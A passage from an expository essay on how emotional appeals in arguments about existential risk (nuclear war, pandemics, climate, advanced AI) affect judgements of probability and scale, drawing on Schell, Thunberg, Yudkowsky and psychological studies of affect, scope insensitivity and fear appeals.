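# Emotional Appeals in Arguments about Existential Risk, and Whether Emotion Should Inform Risk Judgement

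## What an emotional appeal is and what it could change

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future prospects. Writers on the subject most often discuss nuclear war, engineered pandemics, extreme climate change and advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Many of these writers want readers to feel the danger as well as understand it. They describe dying children and burning houses, or tell the audience to be afraid. Critics answer that fear is a poor guide to probability, and some add that it paralyses the people it was meant to spur to action.

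An emotional appeal is a feature of a message that the author uses to try to change people's beliefs or actions through their feelings. A speech that bores its audience can still contain one. A table of casualty estimates may terrify a reader, but it isn't an emotional appeal if the statistician who compiled it only wanted to inform.

Affect is a quick sense that something is good or bad. It is weaker and less specific than an emotion. For example, the word "plutonium" may strike someone as nasty without frightening them. An emotion such as fear or anger is directed at something in particular, such as a virus or a company, and usually brings an urge to do something about it.

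Persuasion is the change in belief, attitude or intention that a message produces. Engagement is what people do with a message, such as reading on, sharing it, discussing it, looking for more information or acting. Either can occur without the other. Someone may share an article to mock it, and someone else may accept every word and do nothing. In *The Fate of the Earth*, the American journalist Jonathan Schell (1982) thought that most of the world had responded to nuclear weapons in the second way. He wrote that hundreds of millions of people acknowledged a threat to their existence and did nothing about it.

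### Four specimens

Schell relied on concrete deaths, drawn from the accounts of Hiroshima survivors. In one, a girl of about three tries to give her dead mother water from a can. In another, a professor stands almost naked by a bridge with a ball of rice in his hand, having left his wife trapped under a roof beam because she urged him to go. Schell then put the reader in the survivors' place, writing that at any moment "each one of us may suddenly become the deranged mother looking for her burned ...". He defended this method by arguing that one has to know what a thing is before one can discuss it, and that "descending into this hell in imagination" might be the only way to avoid the real one. He also expected readers to recoil, observing that thinking about the subject makes people feel sick and putting it out of mind makes them feel well again.

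In *Address at World Economic Forum*, the Swedish climate activist Greta Thunberg (2019) asked her Davos audience directly for fear, without describing a scene to evoke it: "I want you to feel the fear I feel every day." She then demanded action, asking her listeners to behave as if their house were on fire, and ended by saying that it was.

Eliezer Yudkowsky (2023) used a child to make an emotional appeal in *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, an article for *Time*. Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies how to keep advanced AI from harming people, called for an indefinite worldwide halt to large AI training runs, with airstrikes on rogue data centres if necessary. If governments did this, he wrote, he and his partner would hold each other, because "now there's a chance that maybe Nina will live". The passage uses one named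 girl to represent eight billion people. A few lines later, he warned policymakers that business as usual means "their own kids are going to die too", which shifts the appeal from a child in his household to the children in theirs.

Elsewhere in the article, Yudkowsky described the grief of a parent who watches a daughter lose her first tooth and expects her never to grow up, and he presented this as the conversation insiders were having. A reader could easily infer that people who know AI well generally expect their children to die. That is a factual claim about expert opinion, and it is doubtful because Yudkowsky is among the most pessimistic people in his field. A moving anecdote can change beliefs by implying such a claim, even if the emotion itself has no effect.

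Yudkowsky later made the case at length in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2025), written with MIRI's president, Nate Soares. They claim that if anyone builds an artificial superintelligence with anything like present techniques, then "everyone, everywhere on Earth, will die". The sentence gets its force from its flat tone and lack of exceptions, rather than from an image of a child or a deathbed. They add, "We are not exaggerating for effect." The bluntness was sincere, but it was also deliberate. According to *Book Review*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, MIRI believes that the public has tired of carefully tested messages and might respond to a clear case, while more moderate campaigners think that caution lets them keep talking to governments and industry. The reviewer noted that both camps believe what they say and also think it is better publicity.

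### Three judgements

A message about extinction can change a reader's view of how probable the catastrophe is, how bad it would be, or what people should do about it. Schell addressed all three. He granted that there were substantial reasons for thinking extinction unlikely: a nuclear war might never happen, the two sides might not use all their weapons if it did, the effects on the ozone layer and the climate might be moderate, and the living world might withstand even severe effects. He concluded only that a full-scale war *could* cause extinction. He made no such concessions about how bad extinction would be. He argued that it would end every human purpose at once, so the stake was, humanly speaking, infinite, and "a fraction of infinity is still infinity". He concluded that people must treat nuclear weapons as though they knew for certain that using them would end the species.

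A reader can accept the first of these conclusions and reject the last. The obvious objection to the step between them is that if the stake is infinite, any probability above zero requires the same response, so the argument applies equally to a nuclear arsenal and to a far-fetched hazard that nobody can rule out.

With finite stakes the structure is easier to see. In the simplest model of such a choice, a precaution is worth taking when

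Δp × L > C

where Δp is the amount by which the precaution lowers the probability of the catastrophe, L is the loss if the catastrophe happens, and C is the cost of the precaution in the same units. Judgements of probability enter through Δp and judgements of badness through L. The decision depends on both and on C as well, so two people who agree about the danger can still disagree about the remedy.

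In a forum thread about Yudkowsky's article, one commenter put the risk from AI at about 1% and thought that, at that level, nearly everyone would call a worldwide shutdown deranged. He thought a shutdown would do serious harm, including delaying life-extending medicine by years. Another replied that 1% of eight billion people is 80 million, which in his view would justify several decades of safety research. At that point they disagreed about how much a 1% chance of losing everyone matters and how much would be lost by avoiding it, not about the 1% itself.

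Judging how bad a catastrophe would be has its own complications, because catastrophes differ in scale. Schell complained that American and Soviet leaders spoke almost interchangeably of the destruction of the warring nations, the end of civilisation, the extinction of humanity and the death of all life on Earth. He doubted that these different events called for the same political response. An account of one burning city could illustrate any of the four equally well, so the horror it arouses doesn't help the reader tell them apart.

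### One claim, written twice

Suppose that a panel of specialists has studied the danger from engineered viruses, and that two writers report its findings. The panel, the figures and the family below are invented. The first writer produces a dry version:

> Thirty specialists reviewed fifty years of laboratory accidents. Their median estimate is a 1% probability that an engineered virus will cause human extinction this century, with estimates from 0.01% to 8%. In the scenario they considered, the virus spreads for three weeks before symptoms appear and kills everyone before a vaccine is ready. They recommend that suppliers screen all orders for synthetic DNA, which they expect would halve the risk.

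The second writer produces a family version:

> Tom is six today, and he has counted the candles twice. His grandmother lights them. Everyone in the kitchen caught the virus three weeks ago, but nobody feels ill. By Friday Tom cannot hold a cup, and his mother, who can hardly stand, holds it for him. There is no vaccine yet. By autumn everyone is dead, in that town and every other.
>
> Thirty specialists reviewed fifty years of laboratory accidents. Their median estimate of the probability that an engineered virus will cause human extinction this century is 1%, with individual estimates ranging from 0.01% to 8%. They recommend that suppliers screen all orders for synthetic DNA, and they expect this would halve the risk.

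Both readers get the same evidence, including who made the estimate, what it rests on and how widely the specialists disagreed. Both can calculate that lowering the probability by half a percentage point through screening would avoid 40 million deaths in expectation (0.005 × 8 billion), which is the average over all the ways the century might go, weighted by their probability. Tom's death is not evidence for the 1% estimate, because the writer made him up. The panel's estimate also implies a 99% chance that this virus never comes, but most of the family version describes what happens if it does.

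The scene does show what the outcome would be like for the people in it, which the dry version does not. Someone who has only thought about human extinction in the abstract might learn something from the scene about how bad it would be.

Tom's story still leaves out part of what would be lost in an extinction. Schell imagined a substance that sterilised everybody and did no other harm. Nobody would die any sooner, but the species would die out, and the loss would consist of all the generations that never came. Those people cannot appear in a story about a sickroom, so a reader moved by Tom's story may be responding to a very large number of deaths, and may not have considered how extinction differs from a disaster that leaves survivors.

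### Whether it moves readers, and whether it should

Whether the family version moves readers more than the dry one is an empirical question. An experimenter can assign the two texts at random and ask each reader how likely extinction is, how serious it would be, and whether suppliers should have to screen their orders. Whether the family version *should* move readers more is a normative question, which the experiment cannot settle. If readers of the family version rate the danger as more serious, they may be overreacting to a sad story, but it is equally consistent with the data that they are reacting properly and that the dry version left its readers less concerned than the facts warrant.

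*Emphasizing emotional altruism in effective altruism*, a post on the forum of a movement that tries to do good using evidence and careful reasoning, takes the second side. It argues that writers need not impose emotional weight on subjects such as extinction, because the events themselves already carry it, and that emotion should serve as the gas pedal and reasoning as the steering wheel. This comparison rests on the empirical assumption, which may be false, that a writer can make people care more about a catastrophe without also changing how likely they think it is.

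Thunberg and her critics often argued about different questions. A year after her Davos speech, Thunberg (2020) recalled being warned that telling people to panic was very dangerous, which is a prediction about the effects of her words. Her answer in *Speech at the European Parliament* (Thunberg, 2019) was about when panic is warranted. She agreed that panicking without need is a terrible idea, but held that someone who wants to save a burning house needs some panic. She could be right that panic is sometimes warranted even if her critics were right about how audiences would respond to being told to panic.

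### When an appeal to emotion is a fallacy

Logic textbooks list "appeal to emotion" as a fallacy. An appeal to emotion is fallacious when the feeling is irrelevant to the conclusion it is meant to support, so the same testimony can be relevant to one conclusion and irrelevant to another. For example, when a widow testifies at a trial about a fatal car crash, her grief doesn't help show whether the defendant was driving, but it is good evidence of how much harm the crash did, and a court setting compensation is right to consider it.

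Read this way, the end of the Davos speech is not a fallacy. Thunberg asked her audience to be afraid and to act because the house is on fire. She did not offer their fear as evidence of the fire. The argument therefore depends on its factual premise, which is what a critic should challenge. In the European Parliament speech, the premise was that around 2030, at a moment she specified to the hour, humanity would set off an irreversible chain reaction that would most likely end civilisation. Soon afterwards she acknowledged that the dates were estimates and might shift somewhat. If the premise is wrong or too precise, the speech contains a factual error, which needs a different reply from a fallacy.

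The dispute over Yudkowsky and Soares's book is also about relevance. Its chapters open with parables. A reviewer on the forum LessWrong said these made the ideas concrete, then asked whether a plausible narrative was also a true one. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) went further and accused the book of offering vague theory, parables and analogies instead of evidence. They have an interest in the answer, since their own AI work has been accused of leading to the destruction of the world, but they are right to ask for evidence for a claim about what will happen. A parable can explain how a disaster might unfold, but it gives readers reason to think the disaster more likely only if the real case is like the story. Showing that it is takes an argument that would work just as well on a reader who felt nothing.

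With the two versions of the virus report, then, whether the reader has made a mistake depends on which judgement they revise. A reader who finishes the story of Tom's birthday and raises their estimate from 1% to 5% seems to have drawn a conclusion from something irrelevant to it. They would not be making that mistake if they kept the estimate at 1% but decided that the world should spend more to reduce the risk.

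## How feelings shape estimates of probability and scale

Psychologists have mostly used ordinary hazards, such as food preservatives and power stations, to study how feelings influence risk judgements. The research began with an oddity in how people rate these hazards.

### Judging risk and benefit from one impression

Alhakami and Slovic (1994) confirmed that people tend to judge activities they consider high in risk to be low in benefit, and linked this pattern to a person's overall evaluation of the activity. Someone who likes nuclear power, for example, tends to think it both safe and useful, while someone who dislikes it tends to think it neither. In reality, though, risk and benefit should rise together if they are related at all, because people put up with dangerous technologies when they are useful, and governments tend to ban those that are dangerous and useless.

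Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues (2000), in *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits*, proposed that people judge both the risks and the benefits of something by how good or bad it feels, rather than by weighing pros and cons. They named this shortcut the affect heuristic. If this is right, telling people only about a technology's benefits should change how risky it seems to them.

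To test this, they asked 213 students at the University of Oregon to rate the risks and benefits of nuclear power, natural gas and food preservatives on ten-point scales. Each student then read a short text about each technology and rated it again. Depending on the student's group, the texts described only high benefits, only low benefits, only high risks or only low risks. The low-risk text on nuclear power described a good safety record and federal inspectors at every plant. After students read it, their average rating of the risk fell from 7.48 to 6.61, and their average rating of the benefits rose from 5.25 to 6.02, although the text didn't mention benefits.

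Many students did not follow the average pattern. The texts changed the rating they targeted in only half of the trials. In 45% of those trials, the other rating moved as the affect heuristic predicts. It stayed the same in 31% and moved the opposite way in 23%.

Finucane and colleagues also had 54 Australian students rate 23 hazards, giving some about five seconds for each and the rest as long as they liked. Across students, the average correlation between perceived risk and perceived benefit was −0.37 under time pressure and −0.12 without it. This fits the idea that people rely on a general impression when they have no time to think, though the sample was small and a second way of calculating the correlations gave a weaker difference.

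Efendic, Chandrashekar and colleagues (2022), in *Risky Therefore Not Beneficial*, repeated the experiment with the texts in a much larger sample of 1,552 people in the United States and Britain, and the findings held up. Reading that a technology was very risky lowered its rated benefit by about one point, and reading that it was very beneficial lowered its rated risk by about 0.6. The low-benefit text was the exception, persuading people that the technology was less useful but not that it was riskier. The original experiment had found the same for nuclear power and food preservatives.

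The link between the two ratings is well established, but neither experiment shows that feelings cause it, so that explanation is still a hypothesis. Efendic and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that people may simply take "risky" to mean "bad". Some participants may also have been making a sensible inference. A student who learns that the government stations inspectors at every nuclear plant could reasonably conclude that the government thinks the electricity is worth having.

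Given this finding, a reader of the family version of the virus report might form a lower opinion of synthetic DNA as a medical tool, even though neither version mentions its medical uses.

### Fear that disagrees with judgement

The affect heuristic is a claim about what people judge to be true, whereas in *Risk as Feelings*, Loewenstein, Weber and colleagues (2001) made a claim about what people do. They observed that in virtually all theories of risky choice, a person assesses how desirable and how likely each outcome is, combines the two and then acts. These theories include emotion only as something the person forecasts. For example, someone might buy insurance because they expect to regret going without it.

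Loewenstein and colleagues distinguished these anticipated emotions from anticipatory ones, the fear or dread a person feels while contemplating the danger. They argued that anticipatory emotions can drive behaviour directly, even against the person's own assessment of the risk. A nervous flyer may know that the plane is safer than the taxi and still be unable to board. They also argued that these feelings depend heavily on how vividly someone can picture an outcome and only weakly on how likely it is. Elliott (1975) had found that people waiting for an electric shock had much the same heart rate whether the chance of getting one was 50% or 100%.

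The contrast is now standard. *Affect, Risk, and Decision Making*, a paper on how to inform patients about cancer, calls fast, instinctive reactions to danger "risk as feelings" and the use of logic and deliberation "risk as analysis". Asking readers for a probability is therefore not enough to measure the effect of an emotional appeal. The appeal could leave a reader's estimate at 1% and still frighten them into supporting a policy they would otherwise have rejected.

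### What people pay to avoid a shock

Rottenstreich and Hsee (2001), in *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks*, tested whether people respond less to probability when an outcome arouses strong feeling. They asked some participants what they would pay to avoid a chance of losing $20, and others what they would pay to avoid a chance of a short, painful but harmless electric shock. These were the median prices:

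| Outcome | 1% chance | 99% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Losing $20 | $1 | $18 |
| Electric shock | $7 | $10 |

People would pay eighteen times as much to avoid a 99% chance of losing $20 as to avoid a 1% chance. For an electric shock, the same increase in probability raised the amount they would pay by less than half. They would pay less to avoid the shock than to avoid the loss when the chance was 99%, but seven times as much when it was 1%.

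Prospect theory, an influential account of risky choice by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, gives a way to describe this. It holds that people value a gamble roughly as

V = w(p) × v(x)

where v(x) is how good or bad the outcome x seems, p is its probability, and w(p) is the weight that the person gives to that probability. For someone who weighted probabilities at face value, w(p) would equal p, and the 99% price would be 99 times the 1% price. Real people give small probabilities more weight than that and large ones less, so a graph of w(p) is steep near 0 and near 1 and flatter in between. Rottenstreich and Hsee argued that strong feeling exaggerates this shape. If the prices are taken as a rough measure of V, a 1% chance received about 6% of the weight of a 99% chance when the outcome was losing money, and 70% of the weight when it was a shock.

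The legal scholar Cass Sunstein named this pattern probability neglect and drew policy conclusions from it. It means reacting to how bad an outcome is while giving little weight to how likely it is. The people in the experiment knew the probability, because the experimenters had told them, but they made little use of it.

Other experiments raise doubts about the explanation. Rottenstreich and Hsee had also asked forty students to choose between $50 and a kiss from their favourite film star. Most took the money when both were certain, but most preferred the kiss when the choice was between a 1% chance of each. *Many Labs 2* (Klein et al., 2018), in which dozens of laboratories repeated well-known experiments, put the same choice to more than 7,000 people and found a very small difference in the opposite direction. It did not repeat the experiment with shocks, so its findings don't challenge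 the prices people gave there, but Rottenstreich and Hsee had used a single theory to explain both results, one of which was not replicated.

The shock prices may also have an explanation that doesn't depend on emotion. McGraw, Shafir and Todorov (2010), in *Valuing Money and Things*, pointed out that anyone can take 1% of $20, whereas a shock has no dollar value to multiply by its probability. People might therefore use probability less for any outcome that isn't money, however they feel about it. This would still matter for extinction, which has no dollar value either. But it would suggest a different remedy, since putting a figure on the loss might then help more than calming the reader.

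The specialists' estimates in the virus report ran from 0.01% to 8%, a factor of 800. Screening all orders for synthetic DNA might be a minor precaution at 0.01%, but it would be one of the most urgent tasks in the world at 8%. A badly frightened reader might neglect probability and respond to both estimates in much the same way.

### Fear and anger

Lerner and Keltner (2001), in *Fear, Anger, and Risk*, showed that two unpleasant emotions can move risk judgements in opposite directions. Students estimated how likely various good and bad events were to happen to them. Fearful students were more pessimistic than angry ones, who were about as optimistic as happy students. Lerner and Keltner attributed the difference to how people see a situation when they feel each emotion. Fear comes with a sense of uncertainty and lack of control, while anger comes with a sense of knowing who is to blame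 and being able to do something about it.

Lerner, Gonzalez and colleagues (2003) found the same contrast outside the laboratory in the months after the attacks of 11 September 2001. They used news stories and writing tasks to make nearly a thousand Americans more fearful or angrier about terrorism. The frightened group rated the risks of terrorism and of unrelated dangers higher than the angry group did.

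The link between fear and higher risk estimates has fairly broad support. Wake, Wormwood and Satpute (2020) combined 136 results from studies of fear and risk and found that fear went with higher risk estimates and more cautious choices, with an average correlation of 0.22. That is a small to moderate effect, and it varied a great deal between studies. Many of the studies also measured how fearful people already were instead of frightening them, so the average doesn't isolate the effect of a frightening message.

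A writer who wants readers to take an extinction risk seriously might therefore want to choose carefully which emotion to arouse. The story of Tom's birthday would mostly arouse fear and sadness. If it ended instead with a company executive who had skipped the screening to save money, readers would probably be angrier and keener to punish someone. If Lerner and Keltner are right, they might also think the next outbreak *less* likely than readers who were only afraid would.

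### Oiled birds and the trouble with large numbers

The expected harm from a disaster depends on its size as well as its probability, and feelings respond oddly to size too. The standard example comes from a survey by Desvousges and colleagues (1993), in *Measuring Natural Resource Damages with Contingent Valuation*. They told shoppers in Atlanta that migrating birds were drowning in uncovered ponds of waste oil, and asked what each household would pay for nets to keep the birds out. Different groups read that the nets would save 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 birds a year. Their average answers were $80, $78 and $88.

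A hundredfold increase in the number of birds raised the average payment by 10%. People offered four cents per bird for the smallest number and about a twentieth of a cent per bird for the largest. Psychologists call this scope insensitivity. Kahneman, Ritov and Schkade (1999) suggested that respondents pictured a single exhausted bird, its feathers soaked in oil, and based their offers on their reaction to that picture, which is the same for any number of birds.

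The survey has many critics. Exxon, which was facing claims for damages after the *Exxon Valdez* tanker spill, paid for the research and had an interest in showing that such surveys produce meaningless figures. Hanemann (1994), in *Valuing the Environment through Contingent Valuation*, objected to the survey's wording and its brief interviews in shopping malls. The questionnaire also described the deaths as "much less than 1%", "less than 1%" and "about 2%" of all the birds. A respondent who cared about the survival of the bird population, rather than about each bird, could reasonably have treated all three as "hardly any". Carson (1997) reviewed other surveys that varied the size of a benefit and found that in most of them people offered more money for a larger benefit.

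Both sides have a point, because they apply different tests. An economist checking whether a survey works may be satisfied if the price people offer rises at all with quantity. For large-scale disasters, it matters more whether concern rises roughly in proportion to the number of victims. A price that rises by a fifth when the quantity rises tenfold would pass the first test but fall far short of the second. Some levelling off is rational, since households have limited budgets and nobody has to pay the same amount for each additional bird. These reasons are weaker when people are rating how bad something is instead of saying what they would spend.

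*Music, pandas, and muggers* (Hsee and Rottenstreich, 2004) contrasts valuation by calculation, in which scope has a fairly steady influence on value, with valuation by feeling, in which scope has much less influence. In one experiment, students said how much they would give to save either one panda or four. When dots represented the pandas, students offered about twice as much for four as for one. When photographs represented them, students offered more for one panda than when dots were used, but about the same for four as for one.

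### Psychic numbing

In *"If I Look at the Mass I Will Never Act"* (2007), the psychologist Paul Slovic, who also worked on the affect heuristic, asked why decent people who would go to great trouble to rescue one person respond so weakly to genocide. He attributed this to psychic numbing, a term he took from the psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton, who had used it for the loss of feeling among Hiroshima survivors. Günther Anders, a philosopher of the nuclear age, had likewise complained that people can kill on a scale too large for them to feel.

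Slovic compared people's reactions to large numbers of deaths with their perception of light. One candle makes a dark room much brighter but makes no visible difference in a floodlit one. Fetherstonhaugh, Slovic and colleagues (1997) tested this comparison by asking students about a plan to save 4,500 lives in a refugee camp by supplying clean water. Support was much stronger when the camp held 11,000 people than when it held 250,000, though the two versions differed only in how many people the plan would not save. Small (2010) describes this as a general pattern in which people value a single life much less when the population at risk is large. The paper *Compassion fade and the challenge of environmental conservation* calls the pattern a mistake, arguing that knowing about people we cannot help is no reason to do less for those we can.

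Slovic considered two models of how concern should grow with the number of lives at risk. In the first, every life counts the same, so concern grows in proportion to the number. In the second, concern rises faster and faster once losses are large enough to threaten the survival of a whole people, with human extinction as the extreme case. He thought that actual feeling follows neither model and levels off as the numbers grow. He also suggested that it might eventually collapse, so that people care less about many victims than about one.

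### Rokia and the statistics

The best-known evidence for that last suggestion comes from *Sympathy and callousness* (Small, Loewenstein and Slovic, 2007). Students earned $5 for filling in an unrelated questionnaire and could then donate some of it to the charity Save the Children. Some read about Rokia, a seven-year-old girl from Mali who was desperately poor and faced hunger, and saw her photograph. Others read statistics about food shortages affecting millions of people in several African countries. Those who read about Rokia gave an average of $2.83, and those who read the statistics gave $1.16. This stronger response to one described person than to a statistic about many is called the identifiable victim effect.

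Small and colleagues then tried to correct the effect by explaining it to another set of students before giving them the same appeals. The two appeals raised nearly equal amounts, $1.36 for Rokia and $1.26 for the statistics. The explanation removed most of the difference by reducing donations to Rokia, and hardly increased donations for the millions. "Insight, in this situation, seems to breed callousness", they told The Psychologist. Adding the statistics to Rokia's story also reduced donations.

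Advice to charities often draws on these results, but later research has cast doubt on them. FORRT, an online project that tracks replications, lists one attempt to repeat the experiment, by Maier and colleagues (2024), and records it as a failure. The estimated effect of identifying the victim was zero to three decimal places. According to Gilad Feldman, a co-author of that attempt, a meta-analysis of 41 results by Lee and Feeley found an average correlation of only 0.05. When Maier and colleagues reanalysed the data to allow for journals' preference for positive findings, the correlation fell to 0.002.

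Kogut and Ritov (2005) reported that one child with a name and a face caused more distress than a group of such children, the kind of result that Slovic's idea of collapse depends on. An attempt to repeat a closely related experiment of theirs, with about 2,000 Americans, did not find the effect on people's willingness to contribute. Feldman calls this attempt a conceptual replication, meaning it tested the same idea without copying every detail of the original. A large effect on ordinary generosity should survive a few changes, though the original procedure might still give a different result. The three largest studies in the meta-analysis, one of them with 12,802 participants, had also already found almost no effect.

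The failed replications count mainly against the claim that one named person reliably moves people more than millions do. They count less against the weaker claim that feelings don't grow in proportion to the numbers involved. The Rokia study isn't needed to explain why the amount people would pay for the bird nets barely changed with the number of birds. For a writer deciding whether to write about Tom, the evidence that naming a victim makes readers much more generous is poor.

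### When the number is everyone

It's unclear whether results about birds and hungry children extend to human extinction. The worst catastrophes in recorded history have killed tens of millions of people. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Cognitive Biases Potentially Affecting Judgment of Global Risks*, argued that much larger numbers, and extinction above all, trigger a different mode of thinking, in which ordinary moral reactions shut off. People who would never hurt a child hear about an existential risk and remark that perhaps humanity doesn't deserve to survive. People who would be horrified to learn that their child had cancer can discuss extinction "with perfect calm", even though it would kill their own children too.

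Yudkowsky offered this as an observation, not an experimental result. Later surveys give it limited support. In *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) asked people in the United States and China whether extinction in the next hundred years would be good, bad or neither. Between 66% and 70% said it would be bad, under 10% said it would be good, and between 21% and 27% chose "neither good nor bad". That last group is remarkably large for an event that would kill everybody, but most respondents don't seem to have abandoned their usual moral sense.

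Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, put a more precise question, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit. Participants compared three outcomes:

- A: There is no catastrophe.
- B: A catastrophe immediately kills 80% of the world's population.
- C: A catastrophe immediately kills 100% of the world's population.

Nearly everyone would rank A, in which nobody dies, first and C, in which everyone dies, last. The question is whether the gap between A and B is greater than the gap between B and C. In a population of eight billion, B kills 6.4 billion people and C kills the other 1.6 billion as well, so the first gap is larger if we count only those deaths. But humanity could recover from B, whereas C would also prevent every later generation from existing. Someone who thinks the second gap is larger therefore finds extinction *uniquely* bad, as Parfit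 did.

Schubert and colleagues put this to 1,251 people in Britain, 855 in the United States and 196 Oxford students. They also tried several variations. In one, the victims were zebras. In another, the catastrophe sterilised people and killed nobody, much like the substance that Schell had imagined. A third asked participants to remember the long-term consequences, and explained that humanity could recover from B but not from C. The last described a very long future without war, crime or depression that would follow if humanity survived. Finally, they asked 71 people who regarded reducing existential risk as the most important cause. The table gives the share who found extinction uniquely bad, among those who had ranked the outcomes in the expected order:

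| What participants read | British public | US public | Oxford students | People devoted to reducing existential risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The three outcomes only | 23% | 19% | 37% | 86% |
| Zebras in place of humans | 44% | 35% | – | – |
| Sterilisation in place of death | 47% | 29% | – | – |
| A reminder of long-term consequences | 50% | 39% | – | – |
| A long and very good future | 77% | 67% | 77% | 95% |

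Without prompting, most members of the public thought the difference between no catastrophe and 80% of people dying was greater than the difference between 80% and everyone dying. Schubert and colleagues attributed this partly to people's strong feelings for the victims, which draw attention to the immediate deaths and away from what follows. On this view, people's feelings are weaker when the victims are zebras, or when humans are sterilized rather than killed, which lets them notice the loss of the species.

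That explanation is plausible, but the experiments test it only indirectly because participants did not report what they felt. Participants may instead have answered differently about zebras because conservation campaigns have taught people to think of animals as species and of humans as individuals. The sterilisation result was also weaker in the American sample, where the difference from the basic version (29% against 19%) could have been due to chance. There is stronger evidence for the effects of describing the future, which appeared in both public samples, and the very good future also changed the Oxford students' answers.

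The majority were not necessarily mistaken, either. Some may have considered the lost generations and decided that people who never exist are not harmed. But in both countries, the reminder of long-term consequences more than doubled the share who found extinction uniquely bad, so many people had apparently not thought about the future at all.

This result counts against the assumption that more emotion leads to a better appreciation of extinction. Neither of the two texts that most often led people to single out extinction described dying children. One was a plain explanation, and the other was a cheerful description of a world without sadness, which may also have moved readers. A harrowing account of the deaths could even make readers less likely to single out extinction, by focusing them more on the victims that B and C have in common.

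### Overreacting to one number and underreacting to the other

The evidence suggests that people give too much weight to a small probability when the outcome arouses strong feeling, but far too little weight to the number of victims when that number is very large. A risk of extinction may be both improbable and enormous, so people are prone to both errors when they judge it.

A rough calculation shows how these effects interact. Suppose that concern is the product of a weight for probability and a value for scale, as in prospect theory. The weights come from the shock prices, where a 1% chance counts for 70% as much as a 99% chance, and the effect of scale comes from the bird survey, where a hundredfold increase in victims adds 10%. A 99% chance that 2,000 birds will die and a 1% chance that 200,000 will have nearly equal expected losses, at 1,980 and 2,000 birds. The model gives the second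 about 77% of the concern it gives the first (0.7 × 1.1). This is fairly close to the ratio of expected losses because overweighting the small probability offsets most of the insensitivity to the number of birds.

With larger numbers, overweighting small probabilities no longer makes up for numbness to scale. A 99% chance of losing a city of 80,000 people means about 79,000 expected deaths, while a 1% chance of losing all eight billion people means 80 million, about a thousand times as many. Yet the same model predicts slightly less concern about the threat to humanity, about 89% of the concern about the city. The model's figures come from unrelated experiments and don't measure how people feel about extinction, but they do show that the one bias can't be relied on to correct the other.

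People asked about extinction in general terms don't appear to neglect probability. Coleman and colleagues asked how likely extinction was this century, and the median answer was 5% in the United States and 15% in China. The American figure is close to the 6% found in a survey of specialists. The researchers also asked how likely extinction would have to be before preventing it became society's highest priority. The median answers were 30% in the United States and 40% in China, well above the estimates of the actual risk, so respondents were not panicking about a small probability.

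One of their experiments made the scale harder to ignore. Before answering about extinction, half of the participants considered a threat to a city of one million people and said how likely it would have to be to deserve top priority. This lowered their median threshold for extinction from 20% to 9.5%. If 20% were the right threshold for the city, a threshold strictly proportional to the lives at stake would be 0.0025% for eight billion people. The participants took the larger number of lives into account, but far less than proportionally. The lower threshold also didn't lead them to prefer spending on extinction risks over spending on healthcare or schools.

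Coleman and colleagues gave another group a short course in multiplying probabilities by consequences. It didn't change their priorities, and their median estimate of the chance of extinction was 5%, compared with 12% among people who hadn't taken the course. The experimenters had not expected this. One possibility they raise is that people's priorities are fairly fixed and do not follow from their stated beliefs about the risk.

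The general question in these surveys may have aroused little feeling, because readers don't picture a particular person when they see the word "extinction". That would explain why the respondents resembled the shoppers in the bird survey more than the people waiting for a shock. A vivid story could make readers respond more like the second group, who would pay similar amounts to avoid a 1% chance and a 99% chance of a shock. It would not necessarily help them distinguish a large disaster from a larger one.

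## When frightening messages persuade

A frightened reader may try to do something about the danger, or may just try to stop thinking about it. Psychologists who study public health campaigns have spent about seventy years working on how to predict which reaction a frightening message will cause. They call a message a fear appeal if it describes a threat to make people adopt a recommended response. A typical example is a cigarette packet with a photograph of a diseased lung and a helpline number. Tom's story followed by the advice to screen DNA orders has the same structure.

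### Two appraisals

Most research on fear appeals now starts from the extended parallel process model, which the communication researcher Kim Witte (1992) set out in *Putting the Fear Back into Fear Appeals*. *The Role of Agency and Threat Immediacy*, a trial of interactive stories meant to discourage heavy drinking, describes the model as one of the most widely applied in the field. In the model, the reader makes two judgements, one after the other.

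The reader first judges how severe the threat is and how likely it is to happen to them. A smoker may agree that lung cancer is dreadful but still think of it as something that happens to other people. If the threat seems trivial or remote, the reader feels little fear and loses interest before considering the remedy.

If the threat seems both serious and personal, the reader becomes afraid and then judges efficacy, which has two parts. Response efficacy is the belief that the recommended action would work, for example that nicotine patches help people quit. Self-efficacy is the belief that one could carry it out, for example that one would keep using the patches after a bad day.

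A reader who is confident on both counts deals with the danger by following the advice, which Witte called danger control. A reader who is afraid but sees no way out reduces the fear instead, which is called fear control. They may deny that the threat is real, avoid the subject, or decide that the author is trying to manipulate them. Schell's remark that people feel well again once they put nuclear war out of mind is a fair description of fear control.

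An older theory, associated with the psychologist Irving Janis, held that moderate fear persuades but too much fear makes people recoil. On that theory, a writer whose message scares people off should make it less frightening. If Witte was right, the writer can instead keep the frightening part and add a remedy that people believe in.

Fear control is hard to tell from ordinary disagreement. A reader who finishes Tom's story and says the specialists are guessing may be protecting herself from a painful thought, or she may have noticed that their estimates differ by a factor of 800. A single reader's reply can't show which. But if readers of the family version doubted the panel more than readers of the dry version did, the story would have to be the cause, since both groups saw the same evidence.

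### Does a message without a remedy backfire?

According to *Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors*, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention favours frightening messages, while the Drug Free Action Alliance, which works to prevent drug abuse, thinks they are ineffective. Researchers have tried to settle the disagreement with meta-analyses, which combine the results of many studies.

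*Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler et al., 2015) combined 127 papers covering 248 samples and 27,372 people. In every study, experimenters showed one group a frightening message and another group a less frightening message or none, and measured attitudes, intentions or behaviour. On average, the more frightening messages moved people in the recommended direction by a little under a third of a standard deviation (d = 0.29). If we picked one person at random from each group, the one who saw the more frightening message would be the more persuaded about 58% of the time.

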